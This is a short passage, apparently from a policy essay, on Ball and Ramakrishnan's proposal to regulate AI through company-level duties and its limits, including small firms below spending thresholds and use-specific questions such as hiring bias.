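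Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that company-based regulation has a clear limit. They don't offer it as the only way to regulate AI, and they leave out narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims. A small company with a dangerous biological model could fall below the spending threshold. For the four-use assistant, company duties would suit the biology risk and the model's security but would not determine how a recruiter or a hospital should use the product. An employer who wants to know whether the assistant ranks women below equally qualified men would still need test results for that use.
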